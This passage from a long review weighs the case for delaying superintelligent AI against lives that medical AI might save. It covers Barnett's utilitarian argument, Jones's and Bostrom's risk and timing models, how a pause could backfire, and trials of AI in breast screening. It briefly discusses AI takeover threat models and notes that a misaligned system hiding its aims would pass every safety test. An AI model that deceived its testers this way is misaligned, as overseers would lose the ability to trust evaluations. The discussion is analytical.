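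When health researchers do discuss catastrophe, they often mean biological weapons. *Deterrence by Resilience*, by a Harvard team (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers the biological risks of general-purpose AI, the governance of biological AI tools and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The team aims to promote innovation as well as security. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) argues that the health care and research community cannot ignore the debate over AI and public safety.

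None of these is a position on losing control of a superintelligence. Patient organisations, medical charities and biotechnology trade bodies may have views on halting frontier training, but their support for medical AI doesn't show what those views are.

### Barnett's challenge to the utilitarian case

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks many supporters of delay misunderstand their own reasons. They usually present the case as simple utilitarian arithmetic, starting from Bostrom's point that extinction would cost vastly more than a few decades' wait. Barnett's objection runs as follows:

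1. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, so nearly all future value would be lost.
2. AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could go on to build a civilisation of their own.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts well-being wherever it occurs, including in machines.
4. The loss is therefore astronomical only if the machines' lives would be worth much less than human lives.
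5. Supporters of delay seldom argue for that, so their case seems to rest on a preference for the human species.

Barnett adds a charge of speciesism to the earlier objection to Bostrom that machines could inherit the future. He compares an AI takeover to ordinary generational change, in which everyone who once ran the world dies and others take their place. If the interests of people alive at the time matter instead, so do the cures they would miss because of a delay. He thinks developing AI quickly is the more sensible personal choice for anyone who puts the risk of extinction fairly low, for example below 15%.

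One critic answered that "comparable moral value" is a strong claim and that Barnett had given no evidence for it. Barnett replied that the uncertainty goes in both directions, since an AI civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours. That reply gives little support to the case for speed. A utilitarian who does not know whether the machines would feel anything has a good reason to find out before giving them control of the universe, and the time this takes would be negligible compared with billions of years.

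Other critics accept the charge. They care whether human civilisation continues and do not mind that strict utilitarianism gives it no special status. Most people probably feel the same way, but anyone who holds this view can no longer claim that impartial arithmetic alone requires delay.

Barnett's 15% is less convincing, because whether to wait also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a year's delay to reduce it to 8% has a better reason to wait than someone who puts it at 40% and expects the delay to change nothing.

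### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, slightly above Piper's, amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If AI would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, a one-year delay would result in 62 million deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million lives. If every existing life counts equally, the delay would therefore have to reduce the risk by 0.76 points to save as many expected lives as it loses.

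More generally, the break-even reduction in risk is *fDt*/*N*, where *D* is the number of people who die each year, *f* is the share of those deaths AI would prevent, *t* is the length of the delay in years and *N* is the population. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths during a one-year delay, the break-even reduction falls to 0.076 percentage points.

It is wildly optimistic to assume that AI would prevent every death from the first day. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that rhetoric is no substitute for results. But a year's delay could lead to just as many deaths if AI's benefits arrived gradually. Suppose AI prevented a tenth of deaths in its first year, a fifth in its second, and so on, until it prevented all of them from the tenth year onwards. Starting a year late would delay each step by a year, so about 6 million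 more people would die each year for ten years, again a total of 62 million. The lower figure of 0.076 is right only if AI would never prevent more than a tenth of deaths, or if later progress would catch up despite the late start.

The result depends heavily on beliefs about safety research. Under the optimistic assumption, a five-year delay must reduce the risk by 3.8 percentage points to break even. If the delay would halve the risk, two people who agree completely about medicine and morality could still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who puts the initial risk at 10% should accept the delay, because it removes five points, while someone who puts it at 5% should refuse it, because it removes only two and a half.

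Counting deaths also gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a 9-year-old. Suppose instead that we count years of life, that people saved from death would live another ten years on average, and that extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The delay would then lose 620 million years of life and extinction would lose 328 billion, so the delay would save as many years as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by only 0.19 percentage points. But if AI also ended ageing, the old and the young could both expect very long lives, and the figure would return to about 0.76.

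A delay that makes AI no safer can still do some good by postponing the danger. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrived, waiting a year would give an expected 820 million victims one more year each. That is more than the 620 million years of life lost to disease on the ten-year assumption. If AI ended ageing, however, each person it saved might gain centuries, and the comparison would then strongly favour developing it sooner.

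Self-interest gives older people more reason than younger people to oppose delaying AI that could save lives. According to 2019 actuarial figures, a typical 25-year-old man in the United States has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, or roughly 0.2% a year, while an 85-year-old man has about a 10% chance of dying within the year. If both cared only about their own survival and expected AI to prevent all deaths, the younger man would accept a one-year delay if it reduced existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, while the older man would require a reduction of 10 points.

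The sum also omits pain and disability, which AI might relieve in people who were not about to die. Including them increases the estimated harm of delay. Counting future people usually favors delay, because even a modest weight on their lives sharply lowers the break-even figure, provided the delay ends.

### Whether failing to prevent a death is like causing one

The arithmetic counts someone who dies because a cure came late the same as someone killed by an AI system. Many people would weigh these deaths differently. In an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, rescuers are driving to save five people from drowning. They may drive past one person drowning elsewhere, but they may not run over a man trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in either case. If killing a bystander counted ten times as heavily as failing to rescue someone, then under the most optimistic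 medical assumption, a 0.076-point reduction in risk would be enough to justify a year's delay.

Defenders of speed could better compare AI development to an ambulance. An ambulance speeding to a heart attack patient slightly increases the risk to every pedestrian on its route. We allow this partly because each pedestrian may need an ambulance one day, and nearly everyone will need medicine too. The comparison supports taking some risk for the sake of cures, but not a risk of several per cent, since no city would tolerate ambulances that dangerous.

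Marc Andreessen has called blocking AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. A government that bans AI research does resemble someone who locks up a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, which is close to killing. But stopping the lifeguard could be right, even if the swimmer dies, if he was about to take out a boat whose engine might explode beside a crowded beach. Andreessen's charge assumes that AI research poses no comparable danger to others.

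People who reject the distinction between killing and letting die cannot condemn every limit on AI development for the deaths that delay causes. If all deaths count equally, the expected deaths from extinction count too, and a limit is wrong only when it is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Whether the sick have a special claim

A woman with motor neurone disease who expects to live two years could die because of a delay that a healthy person would hardly notice. Some philosophers think we should compare individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. On that approach her complaint looks very strong, because she faces near-certain death while each healthy person faces a small extra risk.

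Her complaint also depends on probability. She needs AI to yield a treatment for her disease within two years, and trials to finish in time. If faster development would raise her chance of survival by five percentage points, her complaint is still stronger than that of any one person whose risk of death rises by less than a point. But it is much weaker than the certainty of her diagnosis suggests, and millions of other patients would share the extra risk without any prospect of a cure.

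*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives their campaign's response to the claims of the sick. The campaign knows of nobody who has asked the dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. It recommends that people who fear death arrange to have their brains preserved, which it thinks offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. This will not comfort many patients, because nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain.

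People affected by serious illness disagree about whether to wait. Cason spoke for people who cannot wait, while Pierson, who carries a cancer mutation, would rather wait. A man who replied to Piper's essay had thought about the question as his wife was dying and still favoured caution. Sick people's claim to help is strongest where helping them endangers nobody else, so governments have a reason to fund drug trials and specialised AI systems whatever they decide about superintelligence.

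### Whether a pause would become permanent

Every figure so far depends on development resuming on schedule after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, the pseudonymous essayist wolajacy (2026) argues that it probably would not. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-term fall in the price of computing, and to rapidly growing investment, and argues that progress looks exponential only because spending has risen so fast. In wolajacy's view, investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", and restarting would be difficult. Wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

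If a pause could last far longer than planned, that risk affects the calculation more than any other consideration. Suppose AI would otherwise save everyone now alive, and a planned one-year pause has a 1% chance of lasting until they have all died. That chance alone would mean an expected 82 million deaths, more than the 62 million during the planned year. Longtermists should worry too, because if humanity needs superintelligence to settle other stars, a 1% chance of never building it is about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

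The concern predates wolajacy's essay. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of an indefinite ban in practice, and cites the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing, which may never be lifted. Some critics add that enforcing a lasting worldwide ban would require a powerful global authority, which could become a permanent tyranny and therefore an existential catastrophe itself.

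Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to hear more about the downsides of unchecked AI development, thinks a very long stop is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares people who fear one to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she sees no reason to assume that later generations will be less able to decide than we are.

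If Moore's law continues through an AI winter, as Wolajacy assumes, the computing needed to restart becomes cheaper each year. The essay therefore gives better grounds for expecting a long interruption than a permanent one. That is enough to reassure a longtermist, but for a woman of 70, a thirty-year interruption and a permanent ban are much the same.

Some supporters of a pause want a global one "hopefully lasting decades", during which people would either learn to make AI safe or strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely, a plan described in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). Patients are therefore entitled to ask whether a proposed pause has a fixed term or would last "until AI is safe". A fixed term would give them an end date, though governments could renew it. A pause "until AI is safe" could continue for as long as anyone doubted the evidence, unless the plan specified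 beforehand what evidence would be enough.

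## Mathematical models of how much risk longer lives would justify

Comparing the deaths during a one-year delay with the lives that extra safety would save can show whether to wait that year, but not how many years to wait. It also leaves out the wealth that AI might bring. Two models address these gaps. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in return for higher living standards and longer lives. Bostrom calculates when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. Both models take the danger of AI as an input, so their results are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

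### Risking extinction for wealth

Jones imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI system for as many years as she chooses. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10%, compared with the 2% a year that Americans are used to, but also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

The planner needs a common unit for money and survival. Economists use what people will pay to avoid small risks of death to estimate that a 40-year-old American with 40 years left values those years at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year. That is roughly six times average yearly consumption, which Jones puts at $40,000. He therefore sets present well-being at 6 on a scale where death is 0.

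He first assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 then does a person as much good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. After *T* years of AI, well-being reaches 6 + 0.1*T*, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01*T*). The planner maximises the product of the two:

e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

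One more year adds 0.1 to well-being but carries a 1% chance of losing all of it. The gain equals the expected loss when well-being reaches 10, which takes 40 years. By then consumption is about 55 times today's level, and the chance that AI has killed everyone is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

The planner takes this gamble even though it raises her expected well-being only from 6 to about 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would give her about 6.55, with an 18% chance of extinction instead of 33%, so a planner with even a mild extra dislike of extinction would stop much sooner. The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a gain of 0.1 but an expected loss of 0.12, so she never switches the system on. As Jones points out, nobody knows enough about the danger to rule out either rate.

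Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so enough money can make up for almost any risk. Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than this. They measure the rate with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, well-being in this example is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is therefore 6 at today's consumption, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Using AI for *T* years gives an expected well-being of e^(−0.01*T*) × (7 − e^(−0.1*T*)). This is highest at about 4.5 years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

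Under the same assumption, poorer people should accept more risk from AI than richer people. A person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times her yearly consumption, and one who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times. Running AI is worthwhile for a person if that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 when the risk is 1% and 5 when it is 2%. The poorer person should therefore accept AI even at a 2% yearly risk, provided she shares in the growth, while the richer one should refuse it even at 1%.

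### Why longer lives raise the risk cutoff

In a second version of the model, switching on the AI either kills everyone immediately or proves safe forever. The planner therefore no longer chooses a number of years but finds the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is still worthwhile. Jones assumes that without the AI, growth would stay at 2% and 1% of people would die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. AI raises growth to 10% and may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200.

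| Risk aversion | Yearly risk: years of AI and total risk chosen | One-time risk: cutoff if lives stay the same length | One-time risk: cutoff if AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic, or very nearly) | 40 years, 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years, 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years, 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the first row, 33% is the total risk that the planner chooses to run over 40 years, while 35% is the most she would accept in a single gamble. A gamble with a 35% risk would leave her no better off than without AI.

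Halving the death rate matters so much because longer life and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". A second car adds less to well-being than the first, but a year of life saved from cancer is worth the same as a year lost to a rogue AI. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths reduce its weight by another 1% a year. The whole future then counts for 1/0.02, or 50 years' worth of present well-being. If the death rate halves, it counts for 1/0.015, or about 67 years' worth. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify a 25% risk of extinction, and extra wealth adds the remaining few percentage points.

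Under the model's assumptions, curing disease is a far better reason to risk extinction than economic growth is. At a risk aversion of 2, an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once, without lengthening their lives, would raise the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite wealth, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts all of those people. Jones checks the result in a world with a fixed number of births and no discounting, where doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

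This seems to contradict Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" that safety outweighs almost any delay. The two differ because Jones's planner must use AI now or never, and if she refuses, death rates never fall again. Medicine has been lengthening lives for more than a century without superintelligence, so assuming that death rates would stop falling makes refusal look much worse than it is. A planner who could wait for a safer system would face less risk and still keep most of the long future.

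Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out delay and spending on safety. He addressed the spending in a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a person values her remaining life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to her, or two and a half years' consumption. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger could be justified even if future generations were given no weight. This option changes the choice in the earlier model, because a planner who can pay to lower the risk should usually do so before taking it.

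### Whether speed could make humanity safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has since founded an investment fund focused on AI, argued in a 2020 paper that faster economic growth could improve humanity's chances of long-run survival. In Bostrom's summary, humanity may be living through a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but too little wealth to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they care less about a larger house and more about staying alive, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth lets them afford this protection sooner, even if it raises the risk in the meantime.

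In later work, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell add a simpler reason, which is that faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses together carry a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction until better defences arrive. The total risk is 9.5% if the defences take 20 years and 4.9% if they take 10.

The argument works for dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear war, but much less well for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, such as launching a superintelligence. If the launch carries a 10% risk, launching ten years sooner does not reduce that risk, and may increase it by giving researchers less time to make the system safe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also describe growth that speeds up every kind of technology, including protective ones, whereas AI companies could speed up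 their own models much faster than anyone learns to control them.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom thinks humanity's position is more like that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease considering risky bypass surgery than that of someone playing Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually increasing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. He might die on the operating table, but if he survives he gains years of better health.

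His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400, so that is how many years people could then expect to live. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

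(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present life, the threshold would be 67%.

Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He therefore also models people who value each extra year less than the one before, using a fairly mild rate of decline taken from health economics. For a choice between a guaranteed 40 years of life and a gamble on 1,400, that rate lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to about 93%. Modeling a patient who cared mainly about seeing her children grow up would require a much steeper decline.

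### How long to wait

A heart patient may postpone an operation if surgeons are getting better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%, for a life expectancy of 40 years) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%). The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is *p*₀. Safety research cuts that chance by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. For a cut of 10% a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Someone alive today who waits *t* years for the launch can expect to live

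(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first term counts the years she lives before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting a little longer makes success more likely but gives her more time to die first. Her life expectancy is highest when these effects balance, which happens at

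*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, she should want an immediate launch. With safety progress of 10% a year, the expression equals about 5.37 times the starting risk. A starting risk of 5% gives 0.27, so there is no reason to wait. A risk of 20% gives 1.07 and a wait of about 8 months, and a risk of 50% gives 2.68 and a wait of 9.4 years. The table applies the same formula to slower and faster progress.

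| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops | 69% | 19% | 3.4% |

At a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If researchers learn almost nothing each year, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If researchers learn very quickly, the risk is soon small.

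The bottom row shows the risk of extinction that remains when the wait ends. If progress reduces the risk by 10% a year, a person who cares only about her own life expectancy should stop waiting once it is down to 19%, however high it was at first. A risk that began at 50% would reach that level after 9.4 years. By then about a fifth of the people now alive would have died, and each person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 64%, compared with 50% if the launch came today. Waiting 37 years would reduce the risk to 1%, but about three in five people would die first, so each person's chance of seeing a success would be only 39%. The longer wait would, however, raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 81% to 99%.

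One critic suspected that the formula would postpone the launch forever, because each year's recalculation would recommend another wait. This does not happen if safety research keeps up the assumed pace. After a year, the risk has fallen from 50% to 45%, and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. Decision makers might still procrastinate. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, and adds that the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to feel any hurry.

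### Impatience and better lives

Many people care less about what happens to them in 50 years than about what happens next year. If they discount the future at 3% a year, most of the 1,400 years count for little, while the danger of dying at the launch is discounted less because it comes sooner. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 11.3. With a starting risk of 20%, it rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

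The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. When Bostrom assumes each year after superintelligence is twice as good as a year now and keeps the 3% discount rate, the wait falls to 6.7 years at a 50% starting risk and to zero at 20%.

Even if the future after launch would be infinitely good, the same discounting and safety progress imply that people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, because waiting raises their chance of reaching that future. This result contradicts the claim that AI's benefits are so great that any delay is indefensible.

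### A pause at the end, and tests

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have one, they can examine it in isolation and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then gradually slower progress as the easier problems run out. He therefore favours a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and pausing briefly before its full release.

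The bottom row of the table shows why the pause would be short. Suppose a finished system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and researchers can halve this risk in the first year. While progress is that fast, people should wait until the risk falls to 3.4%. After a year the risk is 10%. If further research then cuts the risk by only 10% a year, people should accept any risk below 19%, so the wait ends. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even best to speed up the earlier research to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

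The plan depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. It also requires a company or government to stop just when its new system is most valuable and its rivals are close behind. If the pause failed, the earlier haste would have brought the danger closer without any benefit.

In another version of the model, the planner does not know how dangerous the system is. The true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. She can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

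Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if decision makers act on the results. He assumes that a dangerous system will probably fail the tests, but a misaligned system that hid its aims would pass every one, and each pass would bring the launch closer.

### Why the old and the sick should prefer haste

Under the timing formula, how long a self-interested person should want to wait depends heavily on age. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, an 88-year-old woman who can expect to live five more years should want no wait, while a 30-year-old man who can expect fifty more should want to wait about 11 years. She would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of living that long. The formula assumes a constant yearly risk of death, which overstates the danger to a healthy man in his thirties, so he could reasonably wait even longer.

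Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore want superintelligence sooner than one that weighted everyone's interests equally. This assumes that the poor would share in the benefits. One objection is that people love their grandchildren, who have time to wait. Bostrom replies that the young also love their grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out.

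The best launch date would be much later if people who reach about 70 have had a full life and further years add little. The old would then lose little by waiting, while an early launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects the idea that further years add little. He thinks they look unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even under present conditions, most old people want to live. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

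### How a pause could backfire

The formulas treat the launch date as if someone could simply choose it. In practice, several companies and governments influence it, and an attempt to slow AI down might have unintended effects, of which Bostrom lists more than a dozen.

If a pause in AI development comes too early and nothing bad happens, the public may refuse another when it would do more good. If campaigners fail to win a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to them. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on training, AI capabilities could jump when it ends, leaving developers less time to learn from intermediate systems.

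A pause could create other dangers, depending on who was still allowed to do AI research. A law that exempted national security could move the research from companies into secret military programmes, which would focus more on weapons and face less public scrutiny. If the pause relied on a treaty, one side might break it, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. If everyone obeyed the treaty, the authority enforcing it could become oppressive, or the pause could become permanent.

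No single pause could go wrong in all these ways, because one that rivals could easily evade is unlikely to end AI development permanently, and one strict enough to end it would leave few rivals to worry about. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He accepts that calling for a pause may also help, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

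He prefers a pause by whichever company is ahead, which could use its lead for extra safety work and would have to resume development when a competitor caught up. This needs no new authority and cannot last for ever. But he estimates that the leaders are ahead by a few months at most, so such a pause would be far shorter than many of the waits in his tables. If two countries are about equally advanced, he suggests they agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

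### Counting only people alive today

The most common criticism of Bostrom's paper is that it counts extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Including future people changes the result a great deal.

An impersonal planner who cares only whether humanity survives would weigh AI risk against the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity, rather than against the 2.5% of people who die each year. If that yearly risk is 0.1%, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when AI risk is below 1%, instead of after 9.4 years.

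If people now alive would give up just a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the same formula would allow a wait of nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. When life expectancy is near its peak, it changes slowly with the launch date, so a modest sacrifice by the living greatly improves humanity's chances.

Bostrom replied to critics that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, but that he does not endorse it as the whole of morality. He thinks philosophers can learn from working out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that nobody can cite the waiting times as advice to governments. Bostrom states in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

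### A trade that kills most people

A harsher objection concerns a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could stand more generally for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A critic imagined an offer to kill 97% of people for certain and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the offer monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble worse, since the offer's survivors could have children and rebuild.

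Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the gains and losses are shared, which is one reason he built the later models. He also distinguished deliberately killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to progress, and pointed out that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

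Those replies explain why the offer is worse than the gamble in some respects, but they don't make the gamble acceptable. The objection also applies to his later models, with smaller numbers. Jones openly makes the same assumption, since his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He accepts that many people would reject this and want lower cutoffs.

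Häggström's demand for collective consent would apply even if a launch improved everyone's odds. People also want things that life expectancy does not measure, such as a world they can understand, or the knowledge that their families and cultures will continue. Doctors respect a patient's decision to refuse surgery for reasons like these.

### The assumed 1,400 years

No treatment has ever stopped human ageing. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) gave an estimated lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years. According to the article, Bostrom cautioned that the estimate is hypothetical, assumes that nobody dies of ageing and has no clinical evidence behind it.

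Some readers thought the assumed life expectancy was arbitrary and suggested a million years instead. In the timing model, with safety progress of 10% a year, that change would raise the risk at which waiting stops only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The result would change much more if superintelligence were less successful. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, people should wait until the risk fell to about 6%, which would take nearly 20 years from a starting risk of 50%.

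Both models also assume that everyone would live longer. If one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived as before, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the simple threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. Neither model includes a future worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the superintelligence. Bostrom notes that a misaligned system might leave some people alive and treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of misalignment, but whether it is a reason depends on how the survivors would live.

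How much patients lose by waiting for superintelligence also depends on what medicine could achieve without it. If other treatments cut the death rate by a fifth, from 2.5% to 2% a year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would rise from 9.4 years to 11.2. If they cut it by 90%, the best wait would be about 32 years, and the risk at launch would be below 2%. Bostrom finds a smaller effect once he adds impatience and a burst of early safety progress. He also doubts that systems short of superintelligence will reduce deaths quickly, because trials and distribution take years. But if specialised systems can help find treatments that work, each treatment reduces what patients lose by waiting for a safer superintelligence.

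## Clinical trials of what AI has delivered to patients

The models that weigh extinction risk against longer lives assume that AI will drastically cut death rates. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can test the AI tools that doctors already use. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which patients are assigned by chance to care with or without the tool. One of the largest such trials of AI is on breast screening.

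### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest, about nine in ten, to one, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a neural network that classifies mammograms, so it is a specialised system.

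*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses (Sánchez, 2026), reports that radiologists using AI software did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 more cancers found.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Doctors call finding one of these overdiagnosis, and a woman who has surgery for it is worse off than if nobody had seen it. The MASAI researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If AI support made radiologists miss dangerous tumours, this number should rise.

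The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly meets that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* wrongly presented the 12% as an established reduction. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly called the difference non-significant.

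Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, while 98.5% of healthy women in both groups were correctly cleared. The gain is statistically significant. Researchers calculate the share caught by dividing the cancers found at screening by all those found at screening or between screenings, which for the AI group is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and if some of those were harmless, the figure overstates the software's benefit.

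The European panel sees the extra tumours detected as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, though a small invasive tumour can also be slow-growing. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain, and a health service short of radiologists could justify buying the software for that reason alone.

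Larger studies without random assignment also found, as MASAI did, that screening with AI detects more cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other differences between the groups may explain part of these gains.

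### Bowels, strokes and eyes

During a colonoscopy, a program can analyse the video and flag possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors using such a program found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with the program and 20.3% without it. The gain in the first trial was mostly in adenomas under a centimetre across, and neither trial followed patients long enough to show whether fewer of them got cancer.

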